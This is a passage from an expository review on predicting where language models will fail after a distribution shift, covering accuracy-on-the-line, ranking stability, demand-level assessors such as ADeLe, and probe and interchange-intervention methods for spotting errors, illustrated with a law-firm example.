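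The argument also covers prompts that are extremely rare rather than impossible. If a kind of prompt makes up a billionth of the text, a model can handle it badly with almost no effect on its average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for learning from examples in a prompt. In their idealized setting, for any model that can learn this way, there is another with almost the same loss that gives the wrong answer.

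This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, but it means that good test scores don't guarantee such lines. The lines depend on what the models have in common, such as similar training methods, and on whether the new setting tests abilities that the old scores also reflect.

### When better models do worse

Sometimes models with higher accuracy in the old setting have lower accuracy in the new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues produced this result in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) by training image classifiers on data with wrong labels. In one experiment, they trained more than 400 models to recognize objects in satellite images. They made the geographic region a misleading clue to the right answer and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5.

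Among models that had memorized every label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy in the old setting was associated with lower accuracy in the new one. The usual positive relation held when the labels were clean, and held more weakly when the models had not fully memorized the noisy labels.

A wrong label has no connection to an image's content, so a model can only memorize it by relying on incidental details. This may do little harm while new images come from the same source, but a shift to another source can change many of those details at once. For a simple linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the chance of misclassifying an example after a shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), under conditions on how the shift lines up with the model's weights. Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses and with the smallest weight it gives them. In their simulations with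 noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy in the old setting but lowered it in the new one, because a larger dataset also contains more wrong labels to memorize.

This evidence comes from images and simulations. Large language models don't usually memorize all their training text, so the result is probably more relevant to fine-tuning a model for a long time on a small, carelessly labelled dataset.

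### Do rankings survive better than levels?

If the models' accuracies on two datasets fall exactly on a line with a positive slope, the models rank the same on both, whatever the slope and intercept. The law firm could then pick the best model for the new client without knowing how accurate it will be. The ranking can also stay the same when the relation is a rising curve.

Real models fall near the line but not exactly on it, so whether two models keep their order on the new dataset depends on how far apart their predicted accuracies are. Suppose each model's new accuracy differs from the line by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two models with predicted accuracies 10 points apart will almost never switch order, but a pair only 1 point apart will switch about 36% of the time.

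Tiny differences in accuracy may not even predict which model will do better on more data from the same source. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset. The runs that scored in the top 15% on one part of the data beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on another part, so choosing the top run would have been close to choosing at random.

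A user may also want to predict how a model's accuracy will rank across several new settings, for example which clients' contracts it will handle worst. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, trained or prompted a second model to predict the first model's errors on individual items, then used the predicted error rates to rank settings. They tested this on tweets from 15 US cities, which classifiers labelled as offensive or not, and on Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, which classifiers labelled by sentiment.

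They scored each ranking with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and true orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the averages for some of the error predictors:

| Error predictor | Cities | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Simple linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |

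The best predictor for cities was useless for product categories, and validating it on the tweets would have given no warning that it would fail on the reviews. Rammouz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the spread of the true accuracies, which had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories. When they artificially widened the gaps between settings, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. The predictor's success also depended on whether the predicted errors matched the classifier's actual errors.

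Benchmark rankings of language models also hold in some settings but change in others. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compared benchmark rankings with the preferences of people who judged models' answers in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.80 with these judgments. English benchmarks had a positive but statistically insignificant correlation, and Spanish ones had none on average. The correlation was especially strong for several benchmarks originally written in Basque rather than translated from English.

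Whether a ranking of models holds across datasets also depends on the quality being scored. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) used language models to grade six models in English, Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. The order of the six models on grammar and fluency was mostly stable across the languages, but on coherence, 5 of the 15 pairs of models switched order between English and Estonian. The paper attributes such changes to the grading rather than the texts. A ranking can therefore change without any change in the models, though six models are too few to show how common this is.

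### Ten labelled examples

The baseline for all these methods is to label a few answers from the new setting. Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tried this with ten examples in *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*. They took models with similar accuracy in the original setting but different accuracy after a shift, and checked how often each method ranked a pair of them correctly.

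Accuracy on the ten examples ranked the models correctly 82% to 91% of the time on three diagnostic sets, two of which came from HANS. Ranking them by confidence worked much worse. On one set it was right only 9% of the time, so the more confident model was nearly always the less accurate one. More elaborate methods, based on which words influenced a model's answer, beat the ten examples by 1 to 6 percentage points, but only with measures the researchers designed around the shortcut each set was built to expose. Someone facing an unfamiliar shift wouldn't know which shortcut to look for.

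The ten examples did worse when the models had different architectures. They gave the right order 61% of the time, compared with 72% for a simple guessing strategy. This comparison included three models per dataset, so chance may have had a large effect.

These results are roughly what one would expect from such small samples. If two models are right 90% and 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a test of ten examples will identify the better one about 95% of the time, with ties decided by coin toss. If the accuracies are 85% and 80%, this falls to about 61%.

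Ten examples are also far too few to estimate a model's accuracy level. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. The firm would have to check about 250 answers to bring the average error down to 2 points, which is roughly what Baek and colleagues achieved on most of their image datasets with a clear line. So agreement-on-the-line can save a lot of labelling where it works.

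A small labelled sample can also test whether the line holds. If the firm's line predicts 82% accuracy and a lawyer finds only 24 correct answers in a random sample of 40, the forecast is almost certainly wrong. A model with 82% accuracy would score that low only about once in a thousand samples.

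## Can the questions a model will get wrong on a new task be picked out in advance?

Even with a correct forecast of 82% accuracy on a new client's contracts, the law firm doesn't know which 18% of the answers a lawyer should fix. To find them, the firm needs an estimate of the model's chance of success on each question, ideally before the model answers. Someone who has used the model for a while could guess where it will go wrong, or the firm could train a second program to predict it.

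### What people expect of a model

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked online respondents how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed respondents how a model had done on a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

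People didn't change their minds on most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers focused on pairs where a change was more likely. BERT, an early language model from Google, learned to predict whether people would change their minds on new pairs, with an AUROC of 0.81.

How a language model does on one question is often a poor guide to whether it will get another right, even when people expect the two to go together. For example, people became more confident that a model could do basic arithmetic after seeing it work out a quantity in an economics problem. Llama 2 solved the economics problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

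This kind of mistake can make a more capable model do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. The same user may conclude the second model can do all mathematics. If they give it equal amounts of the three subjects, it will get a third of the questions wrong, although it can answer everything the first model can.

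To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. The score depends on how cautious the user is. For users who give a model a question whenever they think it is more likely to succeed than fail, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest (0.466). For users who want to be 99% sure, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, and GPT-4 had the lowest score (0.379) and Alpaca the highest (0.392).

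Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are heavily penalized, but the difference they found is very small. With so much weight on wrong answers, a model's score depends almost entirely on the average chance people gave it of correctly answering the questions it missed. That chance works out to roughly 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. These figures rely on BERT's estimates of people's expectations for 500 sampled pairs of questions, and a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance. The more solid result is that people thought each of the eight models would probably succeed on the questions it failed.

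Other research suggests that people are poor at predicting which questions a model will get wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite an online test by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance. They also cite a study by Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answer whether or not it was right.

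Lexin Zhou, who led that review, also led a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which examined whether models make errors on the questions people expect to be difficult. On average, models did better on questions that people found easy. But the larger and more heavily trained models still made some mistakes on easy questions, so no level of difficulty was low enough for users to stop checking answers. These models also declined fewer questions than earlier ones and gave plausible wrong answers instead. People often missed the errors on hard questions.

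All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. People have since had more practice with language models, and the models have changed, so today's users could be better or worse at predicting errors.

### Rating questions by what they demand

How hard people find a question seems to help predict whether a model will get it wrong, but questions can be hard for different reasons. If one question about a contract requires specialist knowledge, another a long chain of reasoning, and a third only patience, people may find all three hard while a model fails just one.

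An *assessor* is a separate predictor that estimates, before a model answers, whether it will succeed on a given item. To build theirs, Zhou and colleagues first split difficulty into *demand levels*, each of which rates how much of one ability or kind of knowledge an item requires. Their collection of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales:

- Eleven are for abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and identifying relevant information.
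- Five are for knowledge, such as natural sciences, social sciences and applied sciences (which include law).
- One is for atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests.
- One is for volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

The last two resemble task frequency and task length, except that a language model estimates them from the question. A nineteenth value, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess is wrong. It is 75 for a question with four equally plausible options.

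The 18 scales run from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to answer a question at level *l*, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues chose this rule so that a 4 in logic and a 4 in chemistry would mean something similar, but they leave proper calibration against human results to future work.

GPT-4o assigns the ratings. For each scale, it gets a written description of every level with three example questions. The researchers applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which took 289,944 ratings.

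To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people who had helped design the scales rated a sample of 50 questions per scale and discussed their larger disagreements. On an agreement index where 0.7 is usually considered good, GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against their consensus. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83, and predictions based on its ratings were similarly good. Raters who had not helped design the scales might agree less with the models.

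The ratings don't require the correct answers, so the law firm could rate questions from a task it has never tested, such as comparing liability clauses, without first asking a lawyer to answer the questions.

### Comparing demands with abilities

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on each scale from its results on the rated questions. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for instance, they keep only questions that rate 3 on logical reasoning and no higher than 3 on any other scale, so that a failure is less likely to have some other cause. They plot the success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 fails about half of the level-4 questions.

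Their simplest example has four scales:

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The model is predicted to fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its extra ability on the third scale doesn't make up for this. If scale 2 were legal knowledge and scale 3 logical reasoning, the model would reason well but not know the relevant rules. The comparison also suggests that a model with an ability of 5 on the second scale might succeed, as might this model on a simpler question.

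The version of the paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 adds a real example. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model gets 90.5% of them right. On the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems, the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model's accuracy is 13.3%.

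On a third benchmark, GPQA, the same model scores 59.1%, slightly below the 61.8% it gets on the easier half of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning but more scientific knowledge. Someone who knew only that all these benchmarks supposedly test reasoning couldn't have predicted this order.

For most questions, the comparison is less clear-cut. Several demands may be close to the model's limits at once, and a list of its abilities doesn't give the combined chance of success. Zhou and colleagues therefore make their predictions with a *random forest*, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions into groups by a series of cutoffs, for example whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3 and then whether the demand for applied knowledge is above 2. For a new question, the tree predicts the model's success rate on the training questions in the same group,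 and the forest averages the predictions of its trees.

Each language model gets its own forest, which learns from that model's right and wrong answers and doesn't use the ability profile. Training a forest took four seconds on a laptop processor, not counting the time to produce the ratings. Fewer than 19 values may be enough, since the researchers report comparable accuracy with only the six most informative.

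### Results on held-out tasks and benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested their assessor on 15 models, from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. They compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question. For one, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to predict success, which took 300 hours of computing for each model. The other is a random forest that uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words.

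They first tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks. Then they withheld whole tasks during training, and finally whole benchmarks. These are the averages, which give more weight to the more accurate models, with calibration error in brackets:

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
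| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Text embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

Demand levels and the fine-tuned model gave the same AUROC on familiar tasks, so comparing them only on those tasks would not have revealed the gap on new benchmarks. The embedding assessor did slightly worse than guessing on the new benchmarks, and its AUROC for GPT-4o was only 0.40. This could happen if the questions in a hard new benchmark are worded like those in an easy old one.

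Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong and the firm sends the riskiest fifth of the questions to a lawyer. If the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 means that this fifth contains about 57% of the errors. An AUROC of 0.75 lowers that share to about 45%, and 0.69 to about 38%, compared with 20% for random selection. Even the best assessor on new benchmarks would therefore leave more than half of the errors unchecked.

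The demand-based assessor's low calibration error may be more useful to the firm, which could add up the predicted chances of error to give a client a reasonable estimate of the number of errors on a task it hasn't tested. The fine-tuned Llama would be much less suitable for this because its predicted and actual rates differ by 12 points on average.

The demand-based assessor may have a lower AUROC within a single task. It scored 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, but much of that score could come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 20 benchmarks ranges from 27% on a set of chemistry problems to 99% on one about dates. If all 20 were the same size, an assessor that knew only which benchmark each question came from and how accurate GPT-4o was on it would have an AUROC of about 0.81, based on the published accuracies.

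An assessor has no access to the model's accuracy on a held-out benchmark, but if the researchers pooled its predictions across benchmarks, its score would still improve when it correctly rated a whole benchmark as hard. This would be of little use to the law firm, because all its questions would belong to one task and it would need to know which of them the model will miss.

### Why reasoning models were harder to predict

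The average of 0.75 on held-out benchmarks conceals a split between two kinds of model. For ordinary language models, the demand-based assessor did almost as well on held-out benchmarks as on held-out tasks. For reasoning models, it did much worse:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, held-out tasks | AUROC, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
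| Llama 3.1, 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 46% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Distilled R1, 7B (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that their collection doesn't cover enough combinations of demands. If nearly all the questions that require advanced chemistry are in one benchmark, withholding that benchmark leaves the random forest with few similar questions to learn from. A random forest can't extend a trend beyond its training data, so it predicts the success rate of the nearest group of training questions. They hypothesize that better coverage would raise accuracy on new benchmarks to the level on familiar ones.

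The second is a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still succeed fairly often at level 5, so the assessor has few examples of questions they reliably fail.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the split. Poor coverage affects every model, since all 15 answered the same questions. A shortage of hard questions could explain the result for o1, but the small distilled version of R1 got 44% of the questions wrong, which gave the assessor plenty of failures to learn from. The distilled model's accuracy is between that of the 11B and 90B versions of Llama 3.2, yet the assessor scored 0.79 and 0.80 for those two and only 0.68 for the distilled model.

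Alternatively, training for reasoning may help more with some kinds of question than with others that have the same ratings. In that case, a forest trained on other benchmarks could not predict how much this training helps on the new one. Adding many very hard questions and seeing whether the gap closes would test the original explanation. The 2026 version uses the same 16,108 questions, so it doesn't run this test, and it still lists the shortage of very hard questions as a limitation.

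That version also has the same 15 models and, after rounding, the same average AUROC values. The newest models are o1, from December 2024, and the distilled versions of R1, from January 2025. The shortage of hard questions has probably become worse for the leading models of 2026. Those models reason before answering, so o1's figures are likely a better guide to them than the overall average.

### Predicting a new model's errors from 100 questions

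An assessor of this kind is specific to one language model. When a vendor replaces its model, someone has to run the new one on thousands of questions with known answers and train the assessor again. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce this to about 100 questions by reusing the results of older models. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose 100 reference questions that many older models have already answered.
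2. Train one "generic" assessor on all the older models. For each model and question, it gets the model's record on the reference questions and some information about the new question, such as how similar its embedding is to that of each reference question.
3. Run the new model on the 100 reference questions only, and let the assessor predict its success on everything else.

For example, if the new model fails most of the reference questions about probability, the assessor can lower its estimate of the chance that the model will answer a new probability question correctly. It can also take into account how older models with similar records did on such questions.

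The researchers tested this on two collections of results. One covered 30 models from different companies on 4,285 questions, and the other covered 14 OpenAI models on 37,529 questions about various kinds of reasoning. They made the test hard by holding out models unlike those used for training. In the second collection, for example, they trained on results from earlier OpenAI models and predicted GPT-4's errors.

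On new questions from familiar datasets, the generic assessor did only slightly worse than assessors trained on the new model's answers to thousands of questions. Choosing the 100 questions at random worked about as well as using more elaborate selection methods.

They then held out whole groups of datasets, such as all the arithmetic questions or all the legal ones. No method was clearly best, and predictions were generally poor. Even assessors trained specifically on the new model did badly on some groups, so the reduction to 100 questions wasn't the main problem. They describe two groups as more predictable, arithmetic and a mix of common-sense, medical and general-knowledge questions. But on arithmetic, a version that used randomly chosen reference questions had an AUROC below 0.4.

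Simpler methods sometimes beat the generic assessor on the held-out groups. One used no information about the new model and predicted how older models would have done. Another learned only from the new model's 100 answers.

How the researchers chose between methods may have contributed to this. They picked the combination of features and classifier that did best on questions from the same datasets as the training questions, and that combination could lose its advantage on other datasets. For instance, an advanced OpenAI embedding did best on familiar data but often did worse than much simpler word vectors on new data. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest using data from a third source, different from both the training and the test data, to choose the combination.

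Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict in unfamiliar settings. The ADeLe results make this look too pessimistic. In the ADeLe study, an assessor based on embeddings also did no better than guessing on new benchmarks, but one based on demand levels scored 0.75 for the same models and questions. So some of the difficulty comes from how the questions are represented. However, the two studies used different questions and models, and holding out a whole kind of reasoning may be a harder test than holding out a benchmark. Researchers would need to rate the demand levels of Pacchiardi and colleagues' questions to find out how much those ratings would help.

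### Judging a whole task without labels

If assessors work on some new tasks and fail on others, it would help to know beforehand which tasks are which. Ren and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025). They gave language models rows of data about individuals and asked how likely each person was to have some characteristic, without showing any solved examples. For example, a model might estimate from someone's age, education and job how likely they are to earn more than a certain amount.

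The models' performance varied greatly between datasets and between tasks on the same dataset, so a model that predicts one column of a table well may predict another poorly. A model's probabilities were also a better guide to which of its predictions were right on tasks it handled well. Its confidence is therefore least informative on the tasks it handles badly, where users most need a warning.

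Ren and colleagues then looked for measures that a user can compute from a model's outputs on a new task without knowing any correct answers. Some were strongly related to how well the model did. A user could calculate these first and rely on the model's confidence in single cases only if they suggest that it will do well on the task. However, the evidence comes from tables with one clearly defined outcome per row, and a question about a liability clause isn't in that format.

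### How many questions to hand to a person

An assessor is useful if it lets a firm accept some of a model's answers and send the rest to a person. How well this works depends on both the language model and the assessor, so PredictaBoard, a framework that Pacchiardi and other researchers introduced in 2025, scores the two as a pair. It uses an *accuracy-rejection curve*, which plots the model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. The questions with the lowest predicted chance of success are rejected first.

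Suppose (with invented numbers) that two models answer the same 100 questions, and an assessor for each model sorts the questions from riskiest to safest into five groups of 20. Model A gets 20 questions wrong, and its groups contain 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 errors. Model B gets 25 wrong, but its assessor is better at finding them, and its groups contain 17, 6, 2, 0 and 0 errors.

| Share of questions rejected | Accuracy of A on the rest | Accuracy of B on the rest |
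|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 75% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 40% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 97.5% | 100% |

Among these cutoffs, the firm has to reject 60 questions with model A but only 40 with model B to get at least 95% accuracy on the answers it accepts. Model B therefore saves the lawyers more work, even though a ranking by average accuracy would favour A. If the assessor guessed at random, both curves would be flat on average, and rejecting questions would not improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues mention that PredictaBoard could be used to compare assessors, possibly including their own.

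Drawing the curve requires knowing the correct answers, so the firm would have to take its cutoff from an earlier task. On the new task, the assessor may rank questions less well, or its scores may be too high. If the firm accepts every answer with a predicted chance of at least 90%, and the scores are 15 points too high, it will accept answers whose chance of being right is as low as 75%.

Rejecting a fixed share of the questions, such as the riskiest 40%, makes inflated scores less of a problem but doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. If model A's error rate on the new task doubled in every group, rejecting 40% would leave 8 errors among 60 answers, an accuracy of 87% instead of 93%. The firm would notice only if a lawyer also checked a random sample of the accepted answers.

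## Do signals inside a model still reveal its errors after a shift?

An assessor that sees only the question can't take into account what happens when the model reads it. Researchers have also tried to predict errors from the probabilities the model gives to possible answers, the variation between its repeated answers, and its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes on to the next. Vendors usually hide the activations of commercial models, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

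### Confidence, agreement and probes

*Confidence* is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. For an answer of several tokens, a common measure is the average log probability per token. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this average corresponds to 0.6 per token, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4. Measuring confidence requires no training, but a model can be confident and wrong. In the invented cipher example, if "own" and "owl" were the only candidates, their scores of 10 and 0.9 would give the wrong word "own" a confidence of about 92%.

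*Sample agreement* measures how similar a model's answers are when it is asked the same question several times. It can reveal uncertainty, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. For example, if a model always mistakes a contract's signing date for its termination date, its answers agree perfectly.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the model's answer is right. It learns the weights from examples of right and wrong answers. A layer can have thousands of activations, so many of them may correlate with errors by chance. Suppose most of the errors in the law firm's training examples came from scanned contracts. The probe could learn to recognize the broken words typical of scans and miss the errors on a new client's clean files.

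Researchers try to avoid this problem by using only the *causal subspace*, the part of the activations that controls the answer, instead of every activation that correlates with errors. They find this part by changing it and observing what the model does.

### Copying part of one run into another

One way to make such a change is an *interchange intervention*. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used it on several tasks, including one in which the model must work out who receives an object. With invented sentences, it works like this:

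1. Run the model on a *base* sentence, "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". The right continuation is "Anna", the first name.
2. Run it on a *source* sentence, "Carl and Dora went to the shop, and Carl gave a book to". The right continuation is "Dora", the second name.
3. Pause the base run at one layer. Replace the part of its activations that lies in the subspace with the same part from the source run, and leave everything else unchanged.
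4. Let the base run continue through the remaining layers.
5. Check the answer. If the subspace holds the position of the right name, the model should now continue the base sentence with "Ben", the second name in that sentence.

"Ben" was not the answer in either of the original runs, so the swap can't have worked simply by copying the source's answer.

In symbols, the changed activations are

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

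where P keeps only the component that lies in the subspace. If a layer had just two activations and the subspace were the first of them, a base of (3, 5) and a source of (−2, 7) would give (−2, 5). In a real model, a quantity such as "second name" is usually spread over many activations. Researchers therefore train the subspace, repeating the swap on many pairs of sentences and adjusting P until the changed runs give the expected answer as often as possible. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that succeed.

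Huang and colleagues turned this test into an error predictor called *counterfactual simulation*. The new question is the source, and the bases are several questions the model is known to have answered correctly. If the swaps change the base answers as the model's new answer implies, that answer probably came from the usual procedure, but if their effects are erratic, the answer is suspect. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires an extra run for every base.

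Another method, the *value probe*, needs less compute. It uses a classifier to identify which value the subspace holds, such as "first" or "second", and predicts a likely error when the value is unclear.

### Why a cause might transfer better than a correlate

When the inputs change, a property that is only correlated with errors may stop being so, as scan quality did in the law firm's case. But a quantity that determines the model's answer should keep determining it as long as the model uses the same procedure, so an unclear value would also be a warning sign in a new language or format.

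This argument assumes that the model keeps the same procedure and that researchers have understood what the subspace represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how the second assumption can fail. Suppose that in the data used to study a translation model, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "man", and no experiment on those data can determine which. The two interpretations lead to different predictions when a text mentions a female doctor.

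A quantity can also control the answer while holding the wrong value. If it clearly but mistakenly encodes "second name", every swap will succeed and counterfactual simulation will not detect the error.

### Ten shifts on five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model had to identify who receives an object, decide whether a price falls within a range, recall facts, answer multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and follow an instruction (a task called UnlearnHP). The researchers fitted the predictors on familiar prompts and tested them under two shifts per task, such as typos, a different language or new wording. All the shifts lowered the model's accuracy, in one case from 98% to 71%.

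Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten shifts. These are four of the results, with the best version of each method:

| Task | Shift | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the object | Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Is the price in the range | Different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
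| MMLU | Distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP | Prompt reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The ordinary probe had scored much higher on familiar prompts, reaching 0.96 for prices. For recipients, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.61 with foreign names and to 0.44, worse than guessing, when the sentences were reworded.

The most direct evidence for the causal argument comes from training the same kind of probe on different activations. When the researchers used activations that controlled the answer, the probe's score rose from 0.61 to 0.81 with foreign names and from 0.44 to 0.67 on reworded sentences. The change made almost no difference on MMLU and UnlearnHP. The controlling activations can be at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary probe already has access to them.

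The results for confidence depended on which tokens the researchers counted. On reworded UnlearnHP prompts, confidence in the tokens that contain the answer scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while confidence in the first few tokens scored 0.74. On longer UnlearnHP prompts, the answer tokens scored higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.63 for the first tokens. The two versions had scored nearly the same on familiar prompts (0.66 and 0.68), so those scores could not have been used to predict which version would work better on each kind of new prompt.

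Counterfactual simulation did best where researchers already knew how the model solves the task. Its gain over confidence was small on MMLU, where questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except their multiple-choice format. On the reworded UnlearnHP prompts, the gain was within the variation between repeated experiments. Nobody has worked out how a model finds a termination date in a contract, so the law firm would have to research that before it could use the method.

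### The same methods on program code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried the approach on two larger open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem and then judged each one with a single word, "Yes" for correct or "No" for incorrect. Running the programs on tests showed whether these verdicts were right. The models were mediocre judges, with an accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, of between 57% and 74% depending on the dataset.

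The researchers looked for a six-dimensional subspace that controls the verdict, so that copying it from a program the model accepts into a run on one it rejects turns "No" into "Yes". They fitted the predictors on programs in Python, C++ or Java and then applied them to one of the other languages. These are the average AUROCs for predicting whether a verdict is right:

| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
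|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Probe on all activations | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the probe on all activations and the two causal methods performed equally well when the language stayed the same. Across the six changes of language, the value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.04 on average (95% interval 0.02 to 0.06). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one.

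Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use existing software libraries. All the methods fitted to Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench scored below 0.5 on BigCodeBench, while plain confidence scored 0.55. When fitted on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence scored 0.67 without any training. For gpt-oss, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in both directions.

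One possible reason is that the kind of mistake changed. In one of the test samples, Qwen3-Coder accepted 58% of its LiveCodeBench programs, close to the 55% that passed the tests. On BigCodeBench it accepted 72%, well above the 40% that passed.

Campos and colleagues also checked whether the subspace helped merely because it was small. Size alone did not explain the benefit for Qwen3-Coder, since randomly chosen subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61 in a new language, while the trained ones scored 0.70 to 0.75. The results for gpt-oss complicate the causal argument, because a subspace that controlled the verdict did not necessarily contain information about whether the verdict was right. In some layers, swapping the trained subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, yet value probes on it scored only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than on random subspaces. In two earlier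 layers, swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, and the probes scored 0.56 to 0.68.

The experiment probably understated gpt-oss's accuracy as a judge, because the researchers had it answer without reasoning first. In a small comparison, reasoning raised its accuracy from 62% to 68% and typically used 1,100 tokens per program.

### Recognizing hard problems or wrong programs

Predictors of whether a program is correct transferred better between benchmarks than predictors of whether a verdict is correct. For Qwen3-Coder, methods fitted on LiveCodeBench scored 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, almost as high as methods fitted on BigCodeBench itself. But most of this success came from recognizing which problems are hard for the model.

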